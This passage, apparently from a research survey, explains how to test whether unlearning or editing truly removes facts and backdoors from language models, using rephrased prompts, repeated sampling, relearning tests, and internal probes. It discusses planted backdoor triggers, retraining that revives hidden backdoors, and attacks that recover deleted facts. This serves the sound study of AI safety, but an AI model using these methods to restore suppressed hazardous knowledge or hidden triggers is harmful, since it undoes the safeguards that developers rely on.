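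Changing the prompt is the easiest test. It can expose an edit that disabled only one wording of a trigger, since fragments of a trigger sometimes work as well as the whole. It can also expose superficial editing, where mentioning the old answer brings it back. Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice questions are a stronger test because they change the form of the answer as well as the question. An edit that fails has left the behaviour in place, but not necessarily intact, since the model may respond only to the new wording.

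Repeated sampling looks for responses that have become rare. If each reply contains the old response with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ replies is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model gives bad replies 3% of the time, one reply would probably look safe, but 100 replies would include at least one bad one about 95% of the time. Finding no bad reply in 100 is only good evidence that the rate is below about 3%. In the LUNAR experiment, repeated sampling revealed the hidden answers before anybody had altered the weights. For a question with four options, the results need to be compared with guessing, because any model will eventually name each option.

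### Relearning tests

A relearning test fine-tunes the edited model briefly and checks whether the old behaviour returns faster than a model could learn it from nothing. If the retraining data contain the very facts in question, a quick return could simply be new learning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this by splitting the forgotten facts in two. They retrained the model on one part, $T$, and tested it on the other, $V$. They then compared it with the original model after the same retraining:

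$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}$$

If the unlearned model reaches 72% and the original 80%, the recovery rate is 90%. Retraining can teach the model to try to answer again, but not the facts in $V$ that are unrelated to those in $T$. If the model answers correctly about those facts again, they must have stayed in the weights.

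For facts learned in pre-training, recovery rates were above 88%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Retraining brought back the forgotten facts even when unlearning had badly damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep. On questions with four options, a model that guessed would get 25%, which in the example is a recovery rate of 31%, so zero isn't the right target. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies would lower the example's 90% recovery rate to about 85%, which is still high.

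Unlearning did seem to remove the random names and birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning, which made up one of their four datasets. The first version of this dataset mistakenly contained duplicate names with different birthdays, and retraining recovered unlearned information. Roger reports in a forum post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, that retraining recovered nothing after they corrected the error. Facts from a short round of fine-tuning may thus be easier to remove than facts from pre-training, though LUNAR's invented contracts show that they aren't always removed. Testing a method only on fine-tuned facts could make it look better than it is.

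The two parts also have to be independent. Guo and colleagues edited a model to say that every player of one sport played golf. Retraining it on the true answers for half the players restored the true answer for all the others, whichever components they had edited. The model only had to learn that these athletes play basketball, so the result doesn't show whether individual facts had survived.

This makes the method hard to apply to a backdoor, which is usually a single association that can't be split into one part to retrain on and another to hold out. A researcher could plant many backdoors, remove them all and then retrain on some. But Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can suppress others with a similar response. Reviving one might also revive or teach the others, so the test would need backdoors with clearly different responses and, for comparison, a model that had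 never contained them.

Whether forgotten facts return also depends on the retraining data. In experiments on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared harmless texts on the same topic as the forgotten facts with texts that only had a similar sentence form. After one fairly long round of unlearning, the same-topic texts restored nothing even after many steps, while the texts with a similar form restored the forgotten keywords after a few. Testing only the same-topic texts would have suggested that the facts were gone. Of the three unlearning methods tested, SCRUB suppressed the keywords soonest and was among the easiest to reverse.

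A model may also resist relearning because it no longer works properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. The version made with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and the one made with Adaptive RMU regained 30. To tell real resistance from collapse, the paper also measured how much each model's processing of general content had changed. A model that recovers little and has changed a lot in this way is more likely to be damaged than to have had the hazardous knowledge cleanly removed.

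When the retraining data do contain the forgotten facts, a control model that never saw them can show how much of the regained knowledge is new learning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained unlearned models on the forgotten TOFU answers and compared them with a model originally trained without those answers. The paper's own method slowed relearning more than several older methods did, but the control relearned more slowly still. Without such a control, results like those of *BLADE* (2026) are difficult to interpret. Its method had the best scores in one of the paper's ordinary TOFU comparisons but did worse after a single pass of retraining on the forgotten data. Some of that decline could reflect new learning that any model would show after one pass.

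Pirate-style training hid a backdoor, and training the style away revived it. This kind of test avoids most of this difficulty because its data don't contain the planted response. The same idea could work for an edit that makes a model refuse. A tester could train the model to answer harmless questions that it now refuses and see whether the forgotten answers also return.

### Looking inside the edited model

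Behavioural tests can miss knowledge that a model still contains but doesn't express. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to most evaluations of unlearning in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. For the same reason, *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, by Patil, Hase and Bansal, evaluates deletion against an attacker who can inspect the model. According to Guo and colleagues, such attacks recovered edited facts both from the residual stream in intermediate layers and by rephrasing the prompt.

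A probe used to test for a trigger has to distinguish the real trigger from fake ones. One used to test for a fact should be trained on other examples, or it may learn the answers itself instead of detecting them in the model. Guo and colleagues trained their probes on athletes whose sports nobody had edited. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a probe can miss a signal that is present. Probes trained on ordinary French, for example, missed the Gaperon trigger's signal in the middle layers.

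Restoring activations from the original model is harder to interpret than removing a single direction, because the restored activations may already contain the answer. Subtracting the same vector for every question can't supply a different correct answer to each, so any answers that return, as they did in the LUNAR experiment, must come from the edited model.

These tests measure different things, so a model can pass one and fail another. If a probe finds the trigger but no prompt or retraining brings back the response, the model probably still matches the trigger but links it less strongly to the response. If the probe doesn't find the trigger but brief retraining brings back the response, the probe has probably missed the signal. Distinguishing a lost match from a changed output requires both internal and behavioural tests.

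### Why passing every test does not prove removal

A failed test can show that something survived an edit, but a pass rules out only the methods tried, because each test covers only some prompts, samples, training data or internal signals. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers, so a tester can't try them all. Retraining tests have similar gaps, since another dataset, learning rate or number of steps might have brought the behaviour back.

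More aggressive testing can't settle whether an edit removed a behaviour or only suppressed it, because any capable model can learn the behaviour with enough retraining, even if it never had it before. It is more useful to compare how much retraining the edited model needs with how much a model that never had the behaviour needs. If both need about the same amount across many kinds of data, removal becomes more plausible, although another method might still restore the behaviour more easily.

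Researchers can better tell removal from suppression when they know what the weights contain. Boglioni and colleagues chose where the model stored its facts, and *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* uses a two-layer network whose stored knowledge can be read directly from its weights. Researchers can't read a large language model's knowledge this way, so a claim of removal has to state which attacks the model withstood and how much effort went into them.
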